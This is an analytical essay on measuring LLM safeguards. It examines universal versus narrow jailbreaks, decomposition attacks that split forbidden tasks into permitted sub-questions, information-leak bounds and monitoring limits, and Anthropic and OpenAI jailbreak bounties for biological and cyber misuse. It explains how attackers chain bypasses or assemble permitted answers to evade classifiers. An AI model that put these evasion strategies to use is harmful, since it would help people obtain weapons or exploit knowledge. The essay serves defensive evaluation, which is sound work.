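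| Route | Blocked steps | Failed attempts | Chance of no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal jailbreak | any number | 200 | 37% |
| Narrow jailbreaks | 30 | 600 | 5% |
| Narrow jailbreaks | 10 | 200 | 37% |
| Narrow jailbreaks | 3 | 60 | 74% |

With 30 blocked steps, an attacker who uses narrow jailbreaks almost certainly loses the account before finishing. With three, that attacker is twice as likely to finish as one who looks for a universal jailbreak. The two routes are equally risky at ten blocked steps, because 200 ÷ 20 = 10. This break-even point doesn't depend on the ban rate. A stricter developer makes both routes riskier, but the narrow route is still safer below ten steps. A developer who reports only that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore leaves out how many steps it actually blocks, which readers need to know to judge whether the report is reassuring.

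The break-even point can rise or fall with the assumptions. If the attacker learns from each narrow jailbreak, so that later ones take 10 attempts instead of 20, the break-even point rises towards 20 steps. Patching also raises it. If the developer fixes each universal jailbreak after it has produced ten answers, someone with 30 blocked steps needs three universal jailbreaks, which take 600 failed attempts, the same number as 30 narrow ones.

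Universal jailbreaks are well suited to sharing. The person who finds one fails 200 times first, but people who copy it from a website fail almost never, which is the situation ASL-3 was meant to prevent. Narrow jailbreaks can be shared too. A list of 30 that covered the whole project would be just as useful to a novice as one universal jailbreak, but a tester who checked each entry for breadth would find none broad enough to report.

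### Why cyber misuse fits less well

The argument is strongest for biological weapons. In its tests of biological misuse, OpenAI divides the process into five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Several of these involve physical work that takes time and can go wrong, so a novice is likely to return to the model with questions. This gives the developer many chances to block a request or notice a pattern, and weeks to patch a jailbreak.

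Some cyber attacks also have many stages. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers map each attack as a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from choosing a target to doing the damage, and look for the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most. But because defenders use the same skills as attackers, a developer can't block most steps without also refusing many legitimate customers. Only a few steps may be both hard for the attacker and clearly harmful enough to block.

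One of these bottlenecks is finding a zero-day, a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about, and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Nearly every developer in the Forum treats this ability as a major warning sign. A criminal group that already knows how to break into networks and extort money may need nothing else from the model. In the worked example, this attacker has one blocked step and can expect 20 failed attempts, which leaves a 90% chance of avoiding a ban. Someone seeking a universal jailbreak still has a 37% chance, so a test that counts only universal jailbreaks would measure the route this attacker has least reason to take.

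Newer models make it easier for attackers to get everything they need from a single request. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into exploits without a human directing each stage, if it has suitable tools and access. A user could give such a model a job that once required dozens of separate questions. Classifiers and monitors may still catch the model during the work, but the attacker no longer has to get a new question past them at each stage.

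Speed is also a problem. An attacker can copy a working exploit at no cost and use it against many targets the same day, so patching the classifiers a day later is too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they left open the question of threats that unfold faster than a developer can respond.

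A single output isn't always enough for a cyber attacker. The exploit may fail against a well-defended network, or the software's maker may fix the flaw. If another tool can already find the flaw, the jailbreak gives no uplift. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that most of its members' thresholds concern people with little skill, who would need help with more than the exploit. But a narrow jailbreak on the right question may be enough for a criminal group that lacks only the exploit, or for a trained scientist stuck on one technical problem in biology.

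## The argument that narrow jailbreaks add up

An attacker who needs thirty answers can get them without a universal jailbreak. One way is to chain narrow jailbreaks, finding a separate bypass for each blocked request or small group of requests. Another is decomposition, in which the attacker splits the task into sub-questions that the safeguards allow, so no bypass takes place. Critics of the universality criterion use both arguments, often together, but the two have different consequences for testers. A tester who counted every narrow jailbreak would find the chain but would see nothing wrong with a model that had answered every sub-question of a decomposed task, because every safeguard had worked as designed.

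### Several techniques for one task

The case for chained narrow jailbreaks depends on the pooled share, which is the share of requests on which at least one technique works. Suppose ten techniques each work on a different one of ten requests. Each has a breadth of 10%, so none is universal, but the pooled share is 100%. A tester who looks only for one broad technique would give this model the same grade as a model with only one narrow jailbreak.

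How long the chain takes depends on how long each bypass takes to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says the testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. If each of 30 blocked steps took a new five-hour search, the total would be 150 hours, or about four working weeks. That is a substantial burden, but it probably wouldn't stop someone who expects a weapons project to last months. The testers were specialists, so a novice might need far longer, though later searches may go faster than the first.

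Anthropic's reply relies on monitoring as well as time. In its June 2026 statement on Fable 5, Anthropic accepted that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. Narrowness matters under this strategy because each search for another jailbreak gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. The protection therefore depends on how often monitoring catches attackers, which a test for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure.

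An attacker chaining narrow jailbreaks may also carry a mistake into every later step if they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. If each of 30 answers independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.9^30, or about 4%. This overstates the difficulty, because real attackers can recheck some answers. A universal jailbreak that makes the model less accurate has the same problem, so the calculation is a reason to measure the quality of answers but provides little evidence about breadth.

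Testers can settle much of this dispute with existing tools. For instance, the effort curve in Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes answers regardless of how many techniques produced them. Decomposition is harder to deal with because the red-teamer may have nothing to report.

### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early theoretical account of decomposition, which they called "mosaic prompts". They treat a safeguard as a filter with a set P of permitted texts. The filter passes a text that belongs to P and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. A complex text w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S, which determines how the parts fit together:

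w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The filter can check whether each part belongs to P. But if the user asks for the parts in separate conversations, the filter has no access to S or to the other parts, so it may pass every part of a text that it would have blocked as a whole. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many legitimate programs also encrypt files, and the other parts of ransomware have ordinary uses too. They point out that Isaac Asimov described much the same loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, where several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person.

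Some jailbreaks also split up a forbidden request, for example by scattering its wording or by leading a conversation towards it gradually. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from decomposition, in which the model never writes a forbidden answer. These jailbreaks still require the model to write one in the end, so a classifier that checks its outputs can catch it.

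The 2023 paper also contains two results about filters that judge a text by its meaning. One applies Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they argue that the difficulty persists in practice and cite virus detection as an example.

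The other result concerns encoded texts. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user gives it, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the reader has the key. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, and the user might hold the key. Since the permitted text might be the forbidden one encoded, the filter must block it too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing.

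This proof is valid, but its conclusion is limited because it treats a text as forbidden whenever a user *might* be able to decode it into something harmful. A developer can avoid the dilemma by blocking texts that are *likely* to be harmful, but then loses the guarantee. Virus scanners work this way and are useful despite their mistakes. The proof also covers only output filtering. An input classifier might detect the user's instructions for the code, though Ball, Gluch and colleagues have found computational obstacles to filtering harmful prompts as well.

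Decomposition does not depend on either result. Even a filter that judged every text perfectly would let the parts through, because the parts are permitted.

### The inferential adversary

If no single answer is forbidden, an evaluator needs another way to identify harm. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues proposed measuring what the attacker learns. They distinguish an attacker who seeks information from a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. For a security adversary, each input q has a set T of forbidden outputs. The attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in T and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure only if the score is 0 for every input and every answer. Jailbreak tests, including tests for universal jailbreaks, fit this pattern.

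An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether the model ever states it. Let p₀(a) be the attacker's belief, before using the model, that a is the answer, and p₁(a) the belief afterwards. In the simple case of one correct answer a*, the leaked information is

leak = p₁(a*) × log [p₁(a*) / p₀(a*)]

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown, and the factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. For example, if one attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 10% to 90% and another's from 0.1% to 0.9%, both beliefs grow ninefold. With natural logarithms, the first leak is 1.98 and the second only 0.02, which is sensible because the second attacker still hardly believes the answer.

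When several answers count as dangerous knowledge, the leak is the sum of this expression over all of them. Answers outside the dangerous set contribute nothing, so making an attacker certain of a harmless or false answer is not a leak by this measure, though it would be by the usual measure of shared information. The measure also accounts for uplift, because an attacker who already knew a dangerous answer learns nothing new from the model.

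Glukhov and colleagues compare their approach with the history of privacy research. Organisations once thought they could safely publish personal records by removing the names, until researchers showed that combinations of harmless details could identify people. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to published data or answers to limit how much they can reveal about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues want AI developers to make a similar change, from checking each answer separately to limiting how much the answers reveal in total.

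### A guarantee and its price

The proposed guarantee limits the expected leak, averaged over the answers the model might give. A defence meets it for k questions and a limit ε if the expected leak is at most ε for the worst choice of k questions and the worst starting beliefs in a stated range. The developer therefore has to specify which questions are forbidden, what attackers might already know, and how many questions they can ask.

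Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a limit for the total from a limit for one answer. If a defence leaks at most ε in a single exchange, then over k separate exchanges

total leak ≤ k × ε + dependence between the answers

The last term is zero if, given the truth about the forbidden question, the model's answers are fixed or independent of one another. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold where there is one true answer and all the model's answers follow from it.

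For decomposition, the dependence term may be the most important part of the formula. Suppose a secret number is the difference between two other numbers, one of which is random. Either number alone reveals nothing about the secret, so ε is 0, but someone with both can subtract to find it. The dependence term accounts for the entire leak. If the parts of a harmful task fit together in this way, limiting only what each answer reveals keeps k × ε small but does not protect against someone who combines the answers.

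Glukhov and colleagues then construct a defence that meets the limit. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, which they assume tells the attacker nothing. If L is the most that any single unprotected answer can leak in expectation, the defence sets

t = ε / L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. Ordinary users then get a fraction t of the value they would have had, wherever the developer applies the defence. Suppose the developer wants to limit the total leak over 30 questions to L, the amount that one bad answer could leak, and the dependence term is zero. Then ε is L/30, and the model answers one request in 30.

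No company could sell such a product, and Glukhov and colleagues offer the defence as an illustration. It is also needlessly crude, because L comes from the most revealing question anyone could ask, and the same t then applies to much less revealing ones. They therefore prove a more general limit for any defence that meets the single-answer guarantee. What an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

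- the permitted leak ε;
- whatever the user would still not know about their own question if they knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- whatever the answer would teach an attacker about harmless conclusions.

The limit uses the forbidden question and attacker's belief that make the last two quantities smallest together. For someone whose question has nothing to do with weapons, the second quantity is large and the limit hardly matters. For a vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as a forbidden one, the second quantity is close to zero, and the researcher may learn little more than the attacker is allowed to. The limit therefore restricts legitimate work near dangerous subjects. The theorem doesn't show how severe that restriction would be for a real model, which depends on how much legitimate and forbidden questions overlap.

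The number of queries matters too, since the guarantee holds only up to k queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculated that if each query leaks I bits about the information an attacker wants, reaching an error rate e takes at least log₂(1/e) / I queries. At 0.1 bits per query, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 67 queries. Halving the leak to 0.05 bits raises the minimum to 133. A developer who can't stop the leak can still reduce it so that attackers need more queries, but this helps only if someone is counting the queries.

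In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ideal monitor that knows exactly what every request provides and has the full history of requests, but doesn't know which people share their answers. Three accounts might ask for three parts of a harmful program because one attacker controls all three, or because three strangers each need one part. The log is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

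The monitor can still block some of the requests at random, and Sun and colleagues worked out how many honest requests this would turn away. Suppose a task has three necessary parts, which honest customers request 50, 30 and 20 times. Blocking the third part for everyone stops the attack and turns away the fewest honest requests, 20. If the monitor blocks that part only half the time, it turns away 10 honest requests on average and the attack succeeds half the time. In general, the lowest achievable success rate for a single attempt is 1 − B/D, where B is the expected number of honest requests blocked and D is the smallest number that must be blocked to stop the attack completely.

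This assumes that requests from honest customers and attackers look equally unfamiliar. If honest customers return under accounts that the developer recognises while the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can do much better by blocking unfamiliar accounts. That advantage disappears when attackers can retry, because they learn from each decision which requests get through, while the developer never learns whether a blocked customer was an attacker. Sun and colleagues conclude that a useful defence needs evidence from outside the log, such as reliable identity checks, or a real cost for opening new accounts. The 2023 paper had already recommended access controls and monitoring of users. Developers therefore have some options against decomposition, but these mostly involve controlling who uses the model, and better classifiers don't replace them.

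### Who can assemble the parts

These results show that permitted answers can carry dangerous information, but not that the person asking can use it. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues conceded that a mosaic attack requires the user to know the structure S and which permitted requests to make. For example, a user can spell out any forbidden text with a model that will print any letter of the alphabet, but only if the user already has the text.

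The formula for leaked information also assumes an attacker who draws the right conclusion from the answers, because it takes the attacker's belief after the conversation as given. The same thirty paragraphs could leak almost nothing to the novice in Anthropic's threat model, even though a trained chemist would learn a great deal from them.

To answer a forbidden question by decomposition, a user has to choose the right sub-questions, check the answers and combine them. Glukhov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the user might sometimes get the overall plan from the model itself. That is possible for common kinds of software, but a request for the plan is closer to the forbidden question than a request for any part, so safeguards are more likely to stop it.

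The attacker can also ask another model to make the plan. In the 2024 paper's small test, models with seven or eight billion parameters wrote the sub-questions for a larger, guarded model and learned more from its answers than they did by trying to jailbreak it. But the test used multiple-choice questions, so the small model only had to recognise the right answer from a list, which a person planning a weapon wouldn't have. Anthropic similarly says of its own tests of biological knowledge that quiz results aren't enough, and that evaluators need trials with real people that resemble the actual threat.

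*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model split each harmful goal into five questions. The model was told to choose questions whose answers would let "a competent person" recover the original task with public knowledge and accessible tools. A model then combined the answers, which removes part of the work. But the questions were still chosen for a competent person, and a novice may lack that competence.

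The best evidence against this objection comes from programming. Sun and colleagues gave a model on the attacker's own computer 491 programming tasks that it couldn't complete directly. For 262 of them, the attacker's model wrote a plan and assembled the guarded model's answers into a working program, without a human expert to supply the structure. The tasks were synthetic and had between two and six parts, so they are weak evidence about long projects. Still, the attacker's model succeeded on about half of them with a single attempt at each request, which makes it hard to argue that assembly always takes a skilled person.

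Mistakes are also much easier to find in programming than in biology. A novice can run a program to see whether it works, then ask for a correction. If an instruction for growing a pathogen is faulty, the novice may not find out for weeks, if at all, and may not know which step was wrong. The objection that novices can't use the parts is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for cyber attacks, where the threat model also often includes people who know how to assemble the parts.

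Better planning models may make decomposition more dangerous only up to a point. If an attacker's own model becomes good enough to plan a task, judge the answers and combine them, it may also be good enough to do the task alone, in which case the guarded model provides no uplift. Decomposition matters most when the attacker's model can organise the work but lacks some of the knowledge. Sun and colleagues tested only tasks of this kind, so their results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are among the most important tasks.

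Defenders of the universality criterion can also reply that a developer can make the classifiers block the sub-questions too. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers and Fable 5's safety margin both do this to some extent. This can work, but it makes the model less useful, as the 2024 theorem describes. The developer would also have to show how little of the task someone could still do by asking permitted questions, which the absence of a universal jailbreak doesn't establish.

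### Results that would refute each side

A trial with novices could refute either side on decomposition. One group would have only internet search, and another would have an unguarded model. A third would have the guarded model, which they could ask any number of permitted questions, and a weaker unguarded model to help with planning. If the third group did no better than the first, the critics would have found a weakness that novices can't exploit. If it did nearly as well as the second, the safeguards would make little difference, even though the developer could truthfully report no universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran a similar experiment, but it had only 24 people and its third group used a jailbreak.

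The risk from chained narrow jailbreaks depends on how long each additional answer takes and how likely the developer is to notice. The critics are wrong about a given model if the tenth narrow jailbreak takes as long as the first and most attackers lose their accounts before they finish. If the time per jailbreak falls quickly, or if attackers can replace accounts faster than the developer closes them, the universality criterion makes the model look safer than it is.

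Evidence from one domain doesn't carry over easily to another. A trial in which novices assembled working programs wouldn't settle whether novices could succeed in biology, where they can't test each part by running it.

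## Prize challenges and bug bounties

A developer can measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by paying outsiders to try. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this by giving participants a fixed list of forbidden questions and offering the largest prize to whoever gets answers to all of them with one technique.

### Anthropic's first contest

Anthropic limited its first contest to invited participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released. It ran the contest through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. From 800 applicants, Anthropic picked 405, including university professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and told them how the system was designed. They had about two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions on CBRN weapons. Anthropic counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts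 and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

Nobody found a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions, even in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic usually says participants spent more than 3,000 hours, the low end of its estimate. Its central estimate, based on usage logs, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic calibrated the logs against participants' self-reported hours and warns that this may have inflated the total.

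Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all and scaled each payment to the number of questions answered, so participants had a reason to report partial successes. These complicate the result because four reports included passing answers to even the most resistant question, so together the participants got half-detailed answers to all ten.

Those answers may not have been very useful. The most successful participants padded their replies and reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and Anthropic concluded that grading was the weakest part of the system. When Anthropic later ran a random tenth of the contest's prompts on a model without safeguards, only about 16% got a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. Refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, and the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

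The classifiers in this contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate Anthropic called impractically high. The result therefore shows that a very strict system can withstand this much effort, but it is weaker evidence that a system customers would tolerate could do the same.

One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count the report. That is reasonable if the contest was a test of the classifiers, but an attacker who found the same error in a released product would still have had the answers.

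Anthropic used the contest to estimate how much the safeguards would slow a real project. It modelled a process with N sequential steps, in which the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise got partial information. The 60% came from the most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If partial information were useless, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic calls the model illustrative, and its assumption that the steps are independent favours the defender, because an attacker who is stuck on one step can keep working on it or look for the answer elsewhere.

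### The public trial of February 2025

The second contest was open to the public for a week and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 13,960 users, who held more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours. The 339 participants it usually cites are only those who passed at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 of those hours. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, cleared all eight levels, which is 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of all users.

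On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody cleared every level until the sixth day. Four entrants eventually did. Two of them won the announced prizes, and Anthropic then paid the other two as well, for a total of $55,000. It judged one entrant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two entrants each used several individual jailbreaks.

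Two of the four successful entrants chained narrow jailbreaks to get detailed answers to the same eight questions as the winner of the universal prize. This is some of the most direct evidence that chaining works against a guarded model. If the company had reported only universal jailbreaks, it would have left out half of the successful entrants.

It's hard to say why a week was enough when two months hadn't been. The trial drew many more people and covered only one kind of weapon. Entrants could also send their answers to an automatic grader many times, whereas participants in the first contest generally got one retry after feedback. Anthropic thinks this made the trial easier than a real attack, because a criminal can test a set of instructions only by following them. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, but Anthropic found that rerunning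 it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the two people who had stopped at the last level.

### Testing the newer classifiers

Anthropic's next bounty offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers it was preparing for ASL-3. Participants got early access to them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's January 2026 paper doesn't name this bounty, but it reports red-teaming of an older pair of classifiers on the same model and then of three newer designs. Each test used eight questions. The table shows how many techniques got answers to more than five of the eight at half detail, which Anthropic calls high-risk vulnerabilities, and how many got answers to all eight.

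| Classifier system | Prompts sent | More than five of eight | All eight | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

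The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack and flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of shadow testing on real traffic. This result is more useful than the first contest's because Anthropic could deploy this system.

The evidence that the final version is stronger than the older pair is weaker than the table suggests. Participants found four techniques that got the older pair to answer everything, using 695,000 prompts. If the final version were just as weak and every prompt had the same chance of success, participants would find 1.1 such techniques on average in 198,000 prompts, and would find none about 32% of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is more informative. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In practice, a few skilled people account for most successes, so the uncertainty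 is larger than these figures suggest.

The rules also changed between the tests. For the two-stage and final versions, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for techniques that answered fewer questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading rubrics, and found that this improved the submissions. Someone who could get six of the eight answers now had less reason to submit them. Some of the drop in high-risk vulnerabilities could be due to the new payment structure, although the larger top prize and the extra help should have had the opposite effect.

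Anthropic's public summary reports one universal jailbreak from the earlier bounty, while the paper reports four for the older pair. The two figures probably come from different contests, since the public trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic has since made the contest permanent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants attack the classifiers on the company's most advanced model through a free test version.

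### The bounty before Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, participants in its external bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic cited this result in its case for the model's cyber classifiers, along with tests by outside organisations. Those organisations also found no universal jailbreak for long agent tasks, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. In a footnote to the launch announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or software set-up that lets a person use the model as if the safeguards weren't there.

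Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Days later, the US government acted on a different, reportedly narrow bypass. The bounty had not revealed this bypass, and couldn't have been expected to, because Anthropic's published result covered only universal jailbreaks.

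0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks of many companies' models, claimed to have eleven that worked against Fable 5 before that bypass became public. 0DIN was advertising its own service, and a raw count doesn't measure how dangerous each bypass is. Still, "none in 1,000 hours" and "eleven" can both be true of the same model because the two bounties had different rules.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

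OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a larger reward for a universal jailbreak than for a set of narrower ones. It covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with tools. The first person to get it to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt would receive $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

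| Bounty | Questions | One prompt for all | Several prompts for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | a set list | $50,000 | at OpenAI's discretion |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added a condition that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. This is a sensible change because it tests two layers of protection at once.

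The two prizes show that OpenAI regarded getting all ten answers with several prompts as a failure, but a less serious one than getting them with a single prompt. Paying more for the single prompt makes sense because it is easier for other people to copy and probably works on questions outside the list. For someone who needs only those ten answers, the two are equally useful.

The gap also changes what participants work on. Suppose someone has a prompt that gets answers to seven of the ten questions and can spend a week either broadening it or finding separate prompts for the other three. With these prizes, broadening has the higher expected payout if its chance of success is more than 40% of the chance of finding separate prompts. For example, if the chance of finding separate prompts is 50%, broadening needs a chance above 20%.

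OpenAI had dropped the fixed second prize by April 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and limited the test to Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. A shorter list makes it easier to win the universal prize with a technique that isn't quite universal. A technique that works on 90% of all possible questions has a 59% chance of working on all five picked at random, compared with 35% for ten.

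In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. None of the four announcements says whether anyone has won. Confidentiality agreements have covered the prompts, answers and findings, so a winner couldn't freely say so either.

### What a null result can rule out

Finding nothing in a long search is evidence, and its strength depends on the length of the search. Let T be the average number of hours that people like the participants need to find one universal jailbreak, and suppose discoveries come at random. The chance of finding none in H hours is

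P(none) = e^(−H/T)

A contest that lasts H hours has about a 5% chance of missing a universal jailbreak that takes H/3 hours to find on average. If it finds nothing, that is good evidence against universal jailbreaks that take fewer than about H/3 hours to find, and weak evidence against any that take longer.

| Contest with no universal jailbreak | Hours searched | Search time it makes unlikely |
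|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first contest | 3,000 | under 1,000 hours |
| Final version of the newer classifiers | 1,736 | under 580 hours |
| Fable 5 | 1,000 | under 330 hours |

Two people working full time would put in 330 hours in about a month. That is a real obstacle for a lone novice, but a small one for a criminal group that expects to make money. The formula also counts every hour equally, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because a skilled attacker can be many times faster than the average participant.

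Anthropic reports in its paper that no participant in the bounty for the two-stage classifiers found a technique that answered every question in full detail. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Developers now treat a bounty as one test among several, but announcements of "no universal jailbreak found" still often omit the hours spent, the prize or the number of people. SecurityWeek, for example, reported the hours for the Fable 5 result but not the prize or the number of people.

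Money affects who takes part and how long they stay. Anthropic's first contest paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is poor pay for a professional. People also join for the challenge or the credit, but a criminal who expects to profit from a jailbreak has a much stronger incentive to continue. Anthropic also noted that participants were paid once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had no reason to push further. It later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of that detail.

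### Narrow finds that nobody reports

When Anthropic published its first results, Willison wrote that he was disappointed with the goal of finding a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The first contest partly addressed this objection, since it paid for partial success and Anthropic published how many questions each report had answered. Outsiders can work out from those figures that the participants together covered the whole list of questions.

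The later designs give outsiders less reason to report narrow jailbreaks. If a bounty pays little or nothing for one, a person who finds it can drop it, keep it, publish it on social media or try to broaden it, and the developer will learn about the weakness in only some of these cases. A prize for universal jailbreaks also draws effort away from attacks that need only one excellent answer to a hard question, which matter most for cyber misuse and misuse by trained scientists. A developer that wanted to know about those attacks would have to pay for them.

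There is still a case for paying this way, because narrow jailbreaks are common and a programme that paid well for each one could spend its whole budget on small variations of the same trick. Reviewing them also takes staff time. Scaled payments with a limit on near-duplicates would solve most of these problems, and Anthropic's first contest came close to that design.

### Secrecy and self-grading

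Both companies require participants in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", the questions, the details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic sets payments on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion".

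The fullest criticism of these terms is an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Both have an interest, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They object that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor or tell a government. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem, as security researchers have long done after an embargo of a few months.

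Secrecy is easy to justify before a fix, because a published jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm. It is much harder to justify afterwards. Old techniques do help people find new ones, but an account that left out the prompts and outputs would reveal very little.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to classify a borderline one as not universal. Anthropic had to make this judgement in the public trial, where it placed the four successful techniques in three different classes. To its credit, it published the borderline case and paid all four entrants, but nobody outside the company could check its grading. The essay proposes a public rubric, a way to appeal to an independent expert, and eventually an outside body to receive and grade reports for every developer.

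A public rubric might encourage gaming like that in Anthropic's first contest, and a detailed one for biological weapons could be dangerous. Anthropic received better reports from participants who had seen retired questions and rubrics, which suggests a compromise. A company could publish its standard of breadth and detail with a few harmless examples, and keep the live questions secret.

Without a bounty, most researchers have no suitable way to report a jailbreak. AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The absence of reported jailbreaks at such a company is almost no evidence of how well its safeguards work.

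### A programme for narrow cyber reports

Anthropic asks security researchers to submit "potential cyber jailbreaks" for review and doesn't require them to be universal. Quartz (2026) reported that the company would launch a new HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government lifted its restrictions. Anthropic's draft severity scale treats breadth as one of four factors, and a narrow technique can receive a high rating if, for example, it uncovers a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

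The terms are also much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They can also send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. However, the programme pays nothing, so it may attract fewer hours of work than a contest with a $35,000 prize. It is better suited to people who have already found a jailbreak than to people deciding whether to look for one.

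Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, since the open one followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. That is probably part of the explanation, but there are also technical reasons to treat the domains differently. A single jailbroken answer can be enough for a cyber attacker, so a programme that ignored narrow reports would miss the most likely kind of failure. A company can also release more information about a fixed cyber jailbreak, because defenders can patch the software it exposed, whereas there is no equivalent way to protect people from a pathogen. Neither reason explains why the biology programme forbids participants from discussing a jailbreak that no longer works.

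## Expert and automated searches for universal jailbreaks

Developers also look for universal jailbreaks without offering prizes, by letting specialists attack a model's safeguards before release and by running programs that try jailbreaks automatically. A specialist can spend days adapting one attack to one model, and gets paid even if it doesn't work on every question.

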